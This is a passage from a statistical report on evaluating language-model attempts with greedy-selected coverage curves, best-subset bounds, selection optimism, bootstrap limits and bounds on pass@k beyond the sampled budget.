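Greedy selection can come close to its worst case. Suppose B solves 30 items, C solves 30 different ones, and A solves 16 of B's and 16 of C's. Greedy selection takes A first because it solves 32 items, and then either of the others adds only 14, for a total of 46. B and C together solve all 60, so greedy selection reaches 76.7% of the best result, just above the 75% guaranteed for two picks.

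The guarantee improves once K exceeds half the pool, because the greedy choice must then share some attempts with the best subset. Any two sets of eight attempts from a pool of ten share at least six. Laitila and Moilanen (2015) used this overlap to derive stronger guarantees in *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions*. For eight attempts out of ten, the guarantee rises from 65.6% to 80.9%. They also give a formula that depends only on the pool size n, but it fails when n is odd. For n = 3 it implies that greedy selection always finds a best subset, which programs A, B and C disprove.

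Greedy selection typically does much better than its worst case. In *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization*, Balkanski, Qian and Singer (2021) calculated upper bounds on the optimum for a range of real datasets. Greedy selection almost always reached at least 85% of the optimum, and often at least 95%.

Random pools give some idea of when greedy selection does well. In *On the Average-Case Performance of Greedy for Maximum Coverage*, Balkanski, Chatzitheodorou and Sentenac (2026) studied a model with n attempts and n items, in which each attempt solves d items chosen at random. In this model, greedy selection's expected result always exceeds the 63.2% guarantee by some constant margin. For large pools, it is close to the optimum if d is large, or if K is much smaller or much larger than n/d. With n/d attempts, the successes are just enough to solve every item if none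 overlap, so avoiding overlap matters most near that budget. At d = 2, greedy selection reaches at most 94% of the optimum on average for some budgets near n/d in very large pools.

Success matrices are less random than this. Some items are much easier than others, so attempts tend to overlap on the easy ones. The average-case results explain why greedy selection often works well, but they don't give an error margin for a particular pool.

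### Why the curve is not an upper bound

The three programs give the following results:

| Selection | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-subset average | 3.33 | 5.33 | 6 |
| Greedy | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Best subset | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Greedy selection can never beat the best subset of K attempts, because the greedy choice is itself one of the possible subsets. The greedy curve is therefore a lower bound on how many items K chosen attempts can solve, and another subset of the same size may solve more.

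At K = 2 the greedy curve is even below the random-subset average, because starting with A rules out the pair B and C, the only pair that solves more than five items. The two curves therefore cross, and the greedy curve is not an upper bound on the average.

The greedy curve is exact at K = 1, where greedy selection picks the best attempt. It is also exact wherever it reaches the pool ceiling, since no selection can do better. It always reaches the ceiling eventually, because each added attempt solves at least one new item until no remaining attempt can.

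In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) used a language model to write criteria for grading legal due-diligence work, then checked how many criteria in an expert's rubric the generated ones matched. In this report's terms, the expert's criteria are the items and the generated criteria are the attempts. Their greedy curve plots the score from selecting generated criteria with full knowledge of the expert's rubric. They correctly call this score a conservative estimate of the best possible coverage, "not an upper bound", until it reaches the pool ceiling.

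On four test tasks, the whole pool matched 87.6% of the expert's criteria on average. Greedy selection matched the same share with 60 generated criteria, so no other selection of 60 could match more. A ranking that did not use the expert's rubric matched only 34.9% with 60. If the language model judged the matches correctly, the best selection would therefore improve on that ranking by exactly 52.7 percentage points. With fewer criteria, the gap between greedy selection and the ranking could understate the possible improvement, because the best selection might beat the greedy one.

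Greedy selection unsurprisingly reached the ceiling at 60 choices. Each expert rubric had 58 to 73 criteria, and 87.6% of that is about 51 to 64, so 60 choices are nearly enough to match each of these criteria with a separate generated one.

### One order for every budget

Greedy selection adds programs without removing any, so a single ranked list contains the selection for every K. The best subset of one size may not contain the best subset of a smaller size. Here the best single program is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no fixed order of the three programs can produce the best subsets' curve of 4, 6, 6. Choosing B and then C gives 3, 6, 6, which is better than greedy selection at K = 2 and worse at K = 1.

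A user who tries programs in order and stops at the first success may care more about the average number of tries than about success at any one budget. With the greedy order A, B, C, the first success comes at position 1 for four items, position 2 for one and position 3 for one, an average of 1.5. The order B, C, A also averages 1.5, and no order does better, so greedy selection is optimal by this measure even though it misses the best pair.

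*CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) uses greedy ordering to decide which language models to call for a query. Its matrix has a row for each query and a column for each model, with a 1 wherever the model answered correctly. On the queries used to build the order, the average position of the first correct model is at most four times what it would be under the best fixed order. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

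### Bounds that do lie above the best subset

The pool ceiling is the simplest upper bound. In the six-item example it is 6 at every K, which is exact for K = 2 but too high for K = 1. In large pools, the ceiling is usually far above what a few attempts can solve.

Dividing the greedy result by its guarantee gives another upper bound. At K = 2, this is 5/0.75 = 6.67, so no pair can solve more than six items. The bound is based on the worst case, so at K = 10 it is more than 50% above the greedy result even if greedy selection found the best subset.

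A third bound uses more information from the matrix. For any starting set of attempts, it is the number of items the set solves plus the K largest gains that individual attempts would bring to it. With A as the starting set and K = 2, the bound is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. It holds because adding the best K attempts to A gains at most the sum of their separate gains, which is at most the sum of the K largest gains in the pool. *Data-dependent Evaluations for Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (Zhang, Tang and Tang, 2026) gives the general version, which also covers attempts with different costs.

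The analyst can calculate this bound after each greedy choice and keep the smallest result. Before any choice, the two largest gains in the example are 4 and 3, so the bound is 7. The bound is 6 after choosing A, and it is 5 + 1 = 6 after choosing A and B, because only C still has a positive gain.

Suppose that in a larger pool, five greedy choices solve 70 items, the ceiling is 100, and the largest remaining gains are 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. Adding these gains to 70 shows that any five choices can solve at most 84 items, so the greedy selection reaches at least 70/84, or 83%, of the best possible result. Dividing 70 by the greedy guarantee gives a bound of 104, which is looser than the ceiling.

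This bound is still loose, because it adds five attempts to a set that already has five. Zhang and colleagues tighten it by subtracting the fewest items that could be lost in cutting the set back to five attempts. Suppose each of the five chosen attempts solves three items that no other attempt in the pool solves. Swapping in the attempt with a gain of 4 then loses at least three items, so the net gain is at most one. No other swap can add anything. The bound falls from 84 to 71, so the greedy selection is within one item of the best.

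Balkanski and colleagues instead ask how many attempts it takes to solve a given number of items. If every attempt that solves an item solves at most four items in total, that item requires at least a quarter of an attempt. In the six-item example, items 1, 2, 4 and 5 each require at least 1/4 of an attempt, and items 3 and 6 at least 1/3. The four smallest shares add up to a full attempt, so a single program cannot solve five items. All six items require at least 1.67 attempts, so this bound allows two programs to solve everything, as B and C do.

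### Finding the best subset exactly

NP-hardness concerns how computing time grows in the worst case, and many pools are small enough to solve exactly. An analyst can write the problem as an integer program. Let x_a be 1 if the selection includes attempt a and 0 otherwise, and let y_i be 1 if the selection solves item i and 0 otherwise:

```
maximize    the sum of y_i over all items
subject to  the sum of x_a over all attempts ≤ K
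            y_i ≤ the sum of x_a over the attempts that solve item i
            every x_a and y_i is 0 or 1
```

The second constraint prevents an item from counting as solved unless the selection includes an attempt that solves it.

Allowing fractions between 0 and 1 turns this into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large. Its optimum is another upper bound, because every actual subset is still allowed. If the solution contains only zeros and ones, it gives a best subset.

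Otherwise, branch and bound can find the best selection. It picks an attempt and splits the problem into two cases, one that includes the attempt and one that excludes it. It then calculates an upper bound for each case and discards any case that cannot beat the best selection found so far. *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1981) describes algorithms of this kind that use linear programs for the bounds. A solver that runs out of time can still report its best selection and the remaining upper bound, which together show how far from optimal the selection could be.

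### When the columns are arbitrary

These calculations are meaningful only when each column is a program that a user can keep. In a HumanEval matrix the columns are just labels, so reordering the entries within rows can change the greedy curve. For the Codex paper's table of eight problems, greedy selection gives 3, 4, 5. Putting a success in the first column for each of the five solved problems would make the curve start at 5. Spreading the 11 successes so that no column has more than two would make it start at 2. The model's results are the same in all three cases, so the differences between the curves don't measure anything about the model. An exact best-subset curve would also depend on the order of the entries.

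An analyst who chose a separate attempt for each item would reach the ceiling of five at K = 1, so the greedy curve is not an upper bound here either.

Even when columns are whole programs, it matters whether the choice of program can differ between items. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) keeps the two cases separate. Its authors used language models to write many heuristics, programs that find good but not necessarily optimal solutions, for problems such as planning the shortest route through a set of cities. They then used greedy selection to produce a single ranking and took the first three or five programs. They also report an "oracle" score, which uses the best program in the whole pool for each problem. They correctly call the oracle an upper bound on any selection from the pool, because it is the pool ceiling for scores that are not just pass or fail.

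When GPT-5-nano wrote programs to find routes through 50 cities, the best of the first three programs gave routes that were on average 6.01% longer than optimal. The best of five gave 5.03%, and the oracle 3.15%. The gap between five programs and the oracle may exist because five programs are too few, because greedy selection missed a better five, or because programs chosen on one set of problems are less suited to the test problems.

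### Small portfolios of reusable programs

Greedy selection is most useful when a few programs can do nearly as much as a large pool. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write controllers for hot steel rolling, in which a mill presses a heated slab thinner over several passes. Each controller is a short Python program that sets the thickness reduction, the wait between passes and the rolling speed. A simulator can run all the controllers in a small portfolio on a new job, and the operator can then use the best result.

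A portfolio's score is the highest reward that any of its controllers achieves in each case, averaged over 81 simulated cases. The best of 18 controllers scored 60.9 alone, and all 18 together scored 65.1. Four greedily chosen controllers captured 90% of this gain, for a score of about 64.7. The second controller chosen was the one that helped most where the first did poorly, not necessarily the one with the second-best average.

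The best possible set of four must therefore score between about 64.7 and 65.1, so a better search could add at most 0.4 points. There are only 3,060 ways to choose four controllers from 18, and checking them all would need no new simulations because the rewards for every controller and case are already known. In a second pool, of 156 controllers, the best one scored 54.5, five greedy choices scored 63.3 and the whole pool scored 64.5. An exact search is harder there because there are about 720 million possible sets of five, but the whole pool's score means it could add at most 1.2 points. All these scores are for the 81 cases used to select the controllers, so they don't measure performance on new cases.

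The bounds based on remaining gains also work for rewards, because a controller's contribution to the best reward shrinks as the portfolio grows. The percentage guarantee is less useful here because it requires nonnegative scores, and some controllers in this study had strongly negative rewards.

*REACOMP* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) reports unions of programs without choosing them greedily. Coding agents studied a language model's attempts at puzzles and used those attempts to write general solvers. Each puzzle gives pairs of input and output strings, and the task is to find a sequence of text replacements that turns each input into its output. Each solver runs on every puzzle without calling a language model, so the columns are real programs. A checker tests whether a proposed answer fits all the examples, so a user can run several solvers and keep an answer that works.

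The table shows the share of puzzles solved on the easier and harder versions of the benchmark. Claude Code wrote one of the solvers, and an agent based on a Qwen model wrote the other six.

| Solvers | Easier set (1,008 puzzles) | Harder set (1,216 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code solver | 80.4% | 69.7% |
| Main Qwen solver | 65.7% | 74.7% |
| These two together | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| All six Qwen solvers | 86.2% | 82.0% |
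| All seven | 91.3% | 84.7% |

On the harder set, the two solvers from different agents together do almost as well as all six Qwen solvers combined. Adding the Claude Code solver to the six Qwen solvers raises the result by 2.7 percentage points on the harder set and 5.1 on the easier one, so it solves puzzles that none of the Qwen solvers can.

These figures also limit the best-subset curve for the harder set. The best single solver, a different Qwen solver, solves 76.2% of the puzzles, so greedy selection would start with it. The pair in the table solves 81.2%, so the best pair must solve at least that share, and at most the ceiling of 84.7%. The published totals do not show whether greedy selection would find the best pair, because its second choice depends on which solved puzzles the solvers have in common. An analyst with the full success matrix could find out by checking all 21 pairs.

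## Optimism when choosing and scoring use the same results

Suppose an analyst tests 20 programs on 100 items, and each program independently has a 0.5 chance of solving each item. The programs are equally good, but their scores vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 items. The highest of the 20 scores averages about 59. If the analyst then runs the top-scoring program on 100 new items, it solves 50 on average.

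The difference of nine items is *selection optimism*, the overstatement that comes from using the same results to choose a program and to score it. It grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of items. With 100 equally good programs, the best score averages about 62 out of 100. With 20 programs and 1,000 items, it averages about 53%. Real differences between the programs also reduce selection optimism. If one program has a true success rate of 80% and the other 19 have 50%, the best score averages 80% and needs no correction.

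Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same problem in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly assigned users. They explain it with Jensen's inequality, which also explains why the plug-in pass@k estimate is too low. The maximum is convex, so the highest observed average is, in expectation, at least as high as the highest true average.

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. Suppose program A has a true success rate of 52% and program B has 50%, but A scores 55% on the benchmark and B scores 58%, so the analyst keeps B. B's score is 8 points above its own true rate and 6 points above the best true rate, and B's true rate is 2 points below A's, a loss that decision theorists call regret. Predicting how B will perform requires correcting the 8 points, but someone who only has to pick a program cares about the 2 points, which correcting B's score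 does not change.

In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that no correction was best for every purpose. The uncorrected score had the least bias when the true differences were large. When the options were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. This method chooses on one part of the data, scores on the other, and then swaps the two. For picking the best option, they recommend the uncorrected scores in all cases because these use all the data. An analyst can therefore use every item to choose programs, but may still need held-out items to estimate how good the choice is.

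### Greedy sets

Greedy selection repeats this choice at every step. In the example with 20 equal programs, the first choice leaves about 41 items unsolved. A typical program solves about 20 of them, but the luckiest solves about 26.

| Programs chosen | Solved on the same 100 items | Solved on 100 new items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 50 |
| 2 | 85 | 75 |
| 3 | 96 | 87.5 |

Two programs picked at random also solve 75 items on average, so careful selection gains nothing, although the greedy curve appears to show a gain of ten items.

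The optimism disappears once the set contains the whole pool, because there is nothing left to choose. If the items are a random sample, the pool ceiling is an unbiased estimate of the share of similar items that at least one of these programs solves.

The greedy score is also not optimistic if it is used only to describe the items in the matrix. If a company has 100 fixed tasks and programs that always give the same output, the score accurately describes performance on those tasks. Optimism arises when someone uses the score to predict results on other tasks, or on new runs of programs whose output varies.

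### Selected programs on new cases

How much the score drops in practice depends on the pool. Siboni and colleagues greedily chose four steel-rolling controllers that could do most of what a pool of 18 could. They then tested their selections on cases they had not used to choose them. First, they chose controllers on a random half of their 81 cases and scored them on the other half, repeating this 200 times. Then they held out one of the four conditions they had varied, such as temperature. Finally, they chose controllers on all 81 cases and ran them on 42 cases outside the original range, such as thicker slabs and thinner targets. The table gives average rewards.

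| Cases used for scoring | Pool of 18: best single | Pool of 18: four controllers | Pool of 156: best single | Pool of 156: four controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out random half | 60.6 | 64.7 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| Held-out condition | 58.1 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 59.1 |
| Outside the original range | 41.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 | 59.9 |

Choosing controllers on a random half of the cases and scoring them on the other half moved the curves by at most 1.2 points. The best single controller lost 0.3 points in the pool of 18 and 1.2 in the pool of 156, which is consistent with more candidates bringing more optimism. Some of the loss may also come from choosing on half as many cases.

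The random halves are a mild test because the 81 cases vary one condition at a time, so each half contains cases very similar to those in the other. Holding out a whole condition lowered every score, but four controllers still did better than one.

The last row mixes selection optimism with a change in conditions. A simple hand-written controller also fell, from 46.7 on the original cases to 37.2 on the new ones. But the best single controller from the pool of 18 failed to finish 5 of the 42 jobs. In one of them it reached a thickness of 5.400015 mm, slightly too thick for its final-pass rule. It then kept requesting a 0.5 mm pass, which the simulator ignores because it is under 1 mm, until the run ended. The four controllers chosen from the same pool failed on only one job. This is good evidence that the greedy portfolio was useful, though all of it comes from one simulated mill.

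Keeping the best of the four results on each job adds no optimism here, because the operator can make the same choice by simulation before rolling the steel.

Choosing among prompts has a similar effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, then used separate questions to compare ways of reporting the result. Choosing the best shortlisted prompt and scoring it on the same questions gave averages 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher than repeatedly choosing on one part of the questions and scoring on the rest. The paper's own estimates of the winner's optimism are larger, from 1.0 to 3.1 points, but its reference score gives all the shortlisted prompts nearly equal weight, so these estimates include real differences between good and bad prompts.

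### The virtual best solver

The virtual best solver is also chosen in hindsight, but separately for each problem. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, showed that the usual calculation overestimates its performance when any solver is randomized. Researchers typically run each solver once per problem and keep the fastest time, which may just reflect a lucky run.

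Cameron and colleagues point out that one randomized solver is enough to cause this optimism. Suppose a deterministic solver always takes 100 seconds, while a randomized one takes 50 or 200 seconds with equal probability. A selector that must commit to one solver in advance does best by choosing the deterministic one. If we record one run of each solver, the faster run averages 75 seconds. Running both solvers at once and stopping when either finishes achieves that average, but no selector that commits to one solver can.

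The extreme case is a portfolio of identical copies of one solver. If the solver's running time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 700 seconds, the fastest of 20 independent copies averages 35 seconds. A selector gains nothing by choosing among identical copies, so the whole apparent improvement is bias.

They measured the effect on SAT solvers, which determine whether a logical formula can be true. They ran 21 randomized solvers 50 times on each of 50 random formulas, and 12 solvers 50 times on each of 44 small but hard ones. For each formula, they used the performance of the solver with the best average over its 50 runs as the corrected standard. The usual calculation gave about 10% more solved formulas than this standard across a wide range of time limits.

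On the random formulas, the average time was 21,350 seconds for the best single solver, 8,367 for the corrected virtual best solver and 5,961 for the usual one, with each failure counted as 50,000 seconds. About 16% of the apparent gain over the best single solver was therefore bias. The bias grew with the number of randomized solvers and shrank with more runs per solver. Even the corrected figure must be slightly optimistic, because the same 50 runs chose each solver and scored it. On formulas from practical applications, there could be little bias because randomized solvers were rarely the fastest.

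The same distinction matters for pass or fail results. If five programs each solve an item in 30% of runs, at least one succeeds 83% of the time. But if an analyst picks a program that succeeded and runs it again, it has only a 30% chance of succeeding again.

Testing a choice that differs from item to item requires new attempts at the same items rather than new items, as in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026). Self-consistency draws several answers to a question and returns the most common one. Bahuguna drew 64 answers per question from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions and found that voting reduced accuracy on most of the questions. An oracle that used the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64, scored 14 points above a single answer for Qwen2.5-7B and 17 points above for Llama-3-8B.

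The oracle was scored on the same answers used to choose the number of votes. To correct for this, Bahuguna split the 64 answers into random halves 500 times, choosing on one half and scoring on the other. This lowered the oracle's score by 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama, but it could test only up to 32 votes. A vote that uses every answer in the pool has only one result, right or wrong, so luck can inflate the oracle's score most there. In a further check on pools of 32 answers, which included the vote of all 32, the overstatement was 4.3 points for Qwen and 4.9 for Llama. Bahuguna therefore lowers the estimate of the achievable gain to 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

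A rule fixed in advance would have missed the drop because it required the drop to exceed the margin of error of the oracle's score, which was more than 5 points for both models. Bahuguna acknowledges that most of that margin came from differences between questions, which cancel out when the two versions of the oracle are compared on the same questions. The confidence intervals for the drops themselves excluded zero.

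Lucky guesses can inflate a per-item best even when each model always gives the same answer to a given question. If four models guess at random on questions with four options, at least one is right 68% of the time, but no way of choosing between them can beat 25%. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026), the per-item best of four models beat the best single model by up to 27.8 points on the same kind of science questions. A program trained to pick a model for each question captured 14.1% of the gain available across all token limits. Some of the rest may be luck that no such program could predict, which makes the result hard to interpret.

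### When the winner is the baseline

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) measures the gap between how often at least one of eight models answers a question correctly and how often the best single model does. When the same questions are used to choose the best model and to score it, its accuracy is too high on average. The gap is then too small on average, because that accuracy is subtracted to calculate it.

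An ordinary confidence interval can still fail because it treats the best model as fixed in advance. Shihab and colleagues instead calculate Clopper–Pearson intervals for all eight models and for the share of questions that at least one model solves, and divide the permitted error rate among these intervals. On 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the gap between the best model's score and that share was 30.7 points. The ordinary 95% interval for the gap was 25.5 to 36.2 points, and their deliberately cautious one was 18.1 to 42.6. Choosing the best model on separate questions avoids the problem and allows a simple binomial interval on the remaining questions.

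The paper also warns against using the same data to select a pool of models and to evaluate a router, which decides which model should answer each question. Otherwise the reported gain will "inherit selection optimism". In the experiments, the researchers used half of each dataset to choose the baseline and fit the routers, and opened the other half only once, for testing. The best router that could be used in practice recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap.

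The direction of the error can even be useful. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a team that picks the best of several models on a set of questions, trains it further and tests whether the update improved it. Reusing the same questions for this test favors the old model, because it was chosen for doing well on them. In their experiments, this lowered the measured gain by 1.07 to 1.75 percentage points. Reuse also means that each comparison needs one new answer instead of two, because the old model's answers are already saved.

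Chen and Li prove that their test approves a useless or harmful update at most 5% of the time, even if the candidate models tend to fail on the same questions. The proof holds only if the team sets its plan for every possible update before seeing the selection results. Their two planned studies did not show that reusing results leads to better decisions than a test on new questions that used the same resources.

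### Three bands for a greedy curve

An analyst can resample items in at least three ways to show uncertainty around a greedy curve. The table shows typical results for the highest-scoring of the 20 equal programs, each of which has a true success rate of 50%.

| Method | Typical center | Typical 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the chosen program and resample the items | 59% | 50% to 69% |
| Choose again in every resample | 63% | 57% to 70% |
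| Choose on half the items and score on the other half | 50% | 36% to 64% |

The first method keeps the greedy order from the full data and recalculates the curve on each resample of items. It estimates how the score of this set would vary if the analyst had picked the set before seeing any results. The resulting interval is centered on the optimistic score, so it tends to be too high for new items. In the example, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 56% of the time. Shihab and colleagues make the same objection to any bootstrap that keeps the selected model fixed. The method is suitable when the order came from other data.

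The second method runs greedy selection again in every resample and scores it on the same resample. It shows how the whole procedure, including the choice of programs, responds to a different mix of items. But it overestimates even more than the first method. The original scores already vary by chance, and resampling adds about the same amount of variation, so the standard deviation of the programs' scores rises from 5 points to about 7, and the highest score rises with it. This makes the method poor for confidence bands but useful for checking stability. The order probably reflects a real difference if greedy selection picks the same program first in 95% of resamples, but probably doesn't if the first pick varies among ten programs.

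The third method chooses the order on half of the items and draws the curve on the other half. It gives an unbiased estimate of how a set chosen using half of the items performs on new ones. The estimate tends to be slightly low for the final set, which the analyst chooses using all the items, because more items usually lead to a better choice. This is the right method for claims about new tasks. The analyst can get a band by resampling the items in the scoring half, which is the first method and is valid here.

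The score is noisier because it uses only half the items. Averaging over many random splits makes the result depend less on any single split. However, the spread between splits is not a standard error, because the splits reuse the same items. With few items, it loses less information to score each fifth of the items in turn, choosing on the other four fifths each time. Related items should stay on the same side of a split.

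An analyst can also combine the last two methods by choosing again in each resample and scoring that choice on the roughly 37% of items the resample left out. This removes the optimism, but each choice uses only about 63% of the items.

All these bands describe selection from one existing pool of programs. They don't show how well greedy selection would do with a newly generated pool. Resampling the programs with replacement doesn't fix this, because each resample leaves out some programs, which lowers the curve.

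### Why a bootstrap of a maximum can fail

The bootstrap can underestimate the bias from picking the highest of several scores, even when the selection is rerun on each resample. Suppose two programs both have a true success rate of 50% and score 57 and 47 on 100 items. The higher of two such scores averages 52.8, so the average bias is 2.8 items, and here the error is 7. The bootstrap resamples from data in which the first program is clearly ahead, so that program wins almost every time and the higher score averages about 57.3. The bootstrap estimates a bias of only 0.3 items because luck produced a large gap between the two scores.

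Collecting more items does not solve this. The chance gap between two equally good programs shrinks, but the noise in the resamples shrinks at the same rate, so the bootstrap is as likely to make a lucky lead look real with 10,000 items as with 100.

Fang and Santos (2014) prove in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* that the standard bootstrap for a function of estimates becomes accurate as the data grow if and only if the function is fully differentiable at the true values. The result applies to estimates that are approximately normal in large samples. One of their examples is the higher of two averages. If the averages are equal, raising the first by one point raises the maximum by one point, but lowering it by one point changes nothing. The function therefore has no single slope at a tie, and the standard bootstrap fails there. Away from ties the function is smooth,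 and the bootstrap works if there is enough data.

Greedy selection picks a maximum at every step, and near-ties are likely in a large pool of similar programs. Because a maximum does not change smoothly at ties, Zhang and colleagues instead give every candidate a weight that changes smoothly with its score. In a simulation with near-ties, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights. But the smooth version estimates the performance of a random choice among the candidates, which may not be what a user who keeps the top few programs wants to know. Splitting the items also avoids the problem, because the order is fixed before the second half is used for scoring.

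### Labels and companion curves

The label of a greedy curve should identify the items used to choose the order and the items used to score it, as in "Greedy order, chosen and scored on the same 100 items". It shouldn't call the curve an "upper bound", because another set of the same number of attempts may solve more items, or "pass@k", because the analyst selected the attempts after seeing their results. The label should also give the size of the pool, since a high score by luck is more likely among 156 programs than among 18.

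The most useful addition is the held-out greedy curve, averaged over many splits and shown beside the random-subset average for the same held-out items. The difference between the two curves is the benefit of choosing programs carefully. In the example with 20 equal programs, both curves pass through 50%, 75% and 87.5%, so the benefit is zero. A greedy curve drawn on the original items would start at 59%.

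A horizontal line at the pool ceiling shows the most that any selection could solve. If readers might mistake the greedy curve for the best possible selection, the plot also needs the exact best-subset curve or a calculated upper bound on it. Like the greedy curve, both are optimistic when the same items are used for choosing and scoring. The best-subset curve is usually more optimistic than the greedy curve because an exact search is more thorough at finding combinations that did well on those items.

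## Budgets larger than the pool

Suppose a model fails an item in all 100 attempts. If its success rate on the item is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% at p = 0.0295. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 3%. At that rate, the model would almost certainly solve the item within 1,000 attempts. At p = 0.0001, which is also consistent with 100 failures, its chance of doing so would be about 10%.

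By the same calculation, showing that an item's pass@1,000 is below 5% would take about 58,000 failures in a row.

The 3% limit applies to one item chosen in advance. In a benchmark of 164 items, some may go unsolved by bad luck, so a limit that covers all the unsolved items at once has to be higher. With 100 attempts per item, a simple correction for 164 items raises it to 7.8%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) studies such limits as a way to decide when to stop sampling. Ecologists often stop when the species curve flattens, but many rare species can still be unseen at that point.

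A model can therefore solve more problems with a larger budget than it solved in the pool. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 attempts per problem from several models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset with 100 attempts per problem and 98.44% with 10,000. A model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability will eventually solve every problem, but settings such as top-p rule out some texts. The number of attempts needed can also be impractically large. The Pythia models solved no problems from CodeContests, a programming benchmark, with 10,000 attempts per problem. A problem can also go unsolved because the benchmark is faulty. The only problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved in a sample of school mathematics had a wrong answer in the key.

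### What n attempts can determine

More items would not solve this problem. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of an unlimited number of items and succeeds on half of them. Every item might have p = 0.5, which would make pass@2 75%. Or half the items might have p = 1 and the other half p = 0, which would make pass@2 50%. One attempt per item would give the same results in both cases.

Singh and Singh generalize this example using moments. The first moment of the distribution of success rates is the average of p over all items, the second is the average of p², and so on. With n attempts per item, the shares of items with 0, 1, 2, ..., n successes contain the same information as the first n moments. Pass@2 equals twice the first moment minus the second, and pass@k depends on the first k moments. The shares therefore determine pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, they usually leave a range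 of possible values, which is a stronger result than the lack of an unbiased estimator.

One exception is when two attempts per item show that the success rates have zero variance. Every item then has the same p, which determines the whole curve. But no finite sample of items can establish that the variance is exactly zero.

Singh and Singh construct pairs of distributions with identical counts by replacing a smooth distribution with a few points that have the same first moments. A small version needs only three attempts per item. In one population, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, half the items have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. Both populations produce 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes equally often, but their failure rates, 1 − pass@k, soon separate:

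| k | Evenly spread rates | Two kinds of item |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1.0% | less than one in a billion |

The first population has some items too hard for the budget, however large the budget is, so its failure rate falls slowly, as 1/(k + 1). The second has no item with p below 0.211, so its failure rate falls exponentially. Singh and Singh's own pair does the same with 64 attempts per item. In another of their pairs, both failure rates eventually fall as 1/k, but one is five times the other.

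### How wide the range is

Singh and Singh examined how much this matters in practice using the public results of Brown and colleagues. They treated each item's success rate over 10,000 attempts as its true rate and calculated the success counts that 16 or 64 attempts per item would produce with unlimited items of the same kinds. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 consistent with those counts.

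| Benchmark and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Range from n = 16 | Range from n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate is between 1.5 and 2,612 times the lowest. A larger factor doesn't necessarily mean a wider range for pass@k itself. CodeContests has the smallest factor but the widest range of possible pass@1,000 values, from 22% to 50%. The 70B model on MATH has the largest factor, but its pass@1,000 must be between 92% and 100%.

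The ranges from 64 attempts, which Singh and Singh calculated with 120-digit arithmetic, are surprisingly narrow, but they hold only if the analyst knows the distribution of counts exactly. A real benchmark of 128 items gives only a rough estimate of that distribution, so the last column does not mean that 64 attempts per item are enough.

Items with success rates between about 1/k and 1/n are a warning sign, because they usually fail n attempts but often succeed within k. Their number does not determine the width of the range, though. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, a single item with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts accounts for all the failure rate at k = 1,000. Every other item has a success rate above 20%, so exact counts reveal the hard item. In a synthetic test, Singh and Singh kept nine hard items fixed and changed only the 119 easy ones. The relative width of the range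 at n = 16 varied by a factor of 28, because the same 16 moments have to describe both the easy and hard items.

### A bound for a finite benchmark

Singh and Singh also give a conservative interval that works for any number of items, provided that they are random draws from a population. The analyst counts the items that failed all n attempts and calculates the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for their share, from a to b. For k of at least n, the population's failure rate is then between

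a^(k/n) and b.

The upper end holds because extra attempts cannot raise the failure rate, and it describes the worst case, in which every unsolved item is impossible. The lower end follows from Jensen's inequality and describes the best case, in which all items are equally hard and further attempts help as much as possible.

For example, if 60 of 164 items fail all 100 attempts, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate at k = 100 runs from 29.2% to 44.5%. At k = 200, the failure rate is between 8.5% (0.292²) and 44.5%, so pass@200 is between 55.5% and 91.5%. At k = 1,000, the upper bound on pass@k is almost 100%, while the lower bound is still 55.5%. The method is safe but uses only the number of unsolved items. With 16 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems, it would typically show only that the 8B model's pass@1,000 is at least 58%.

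### Power laws

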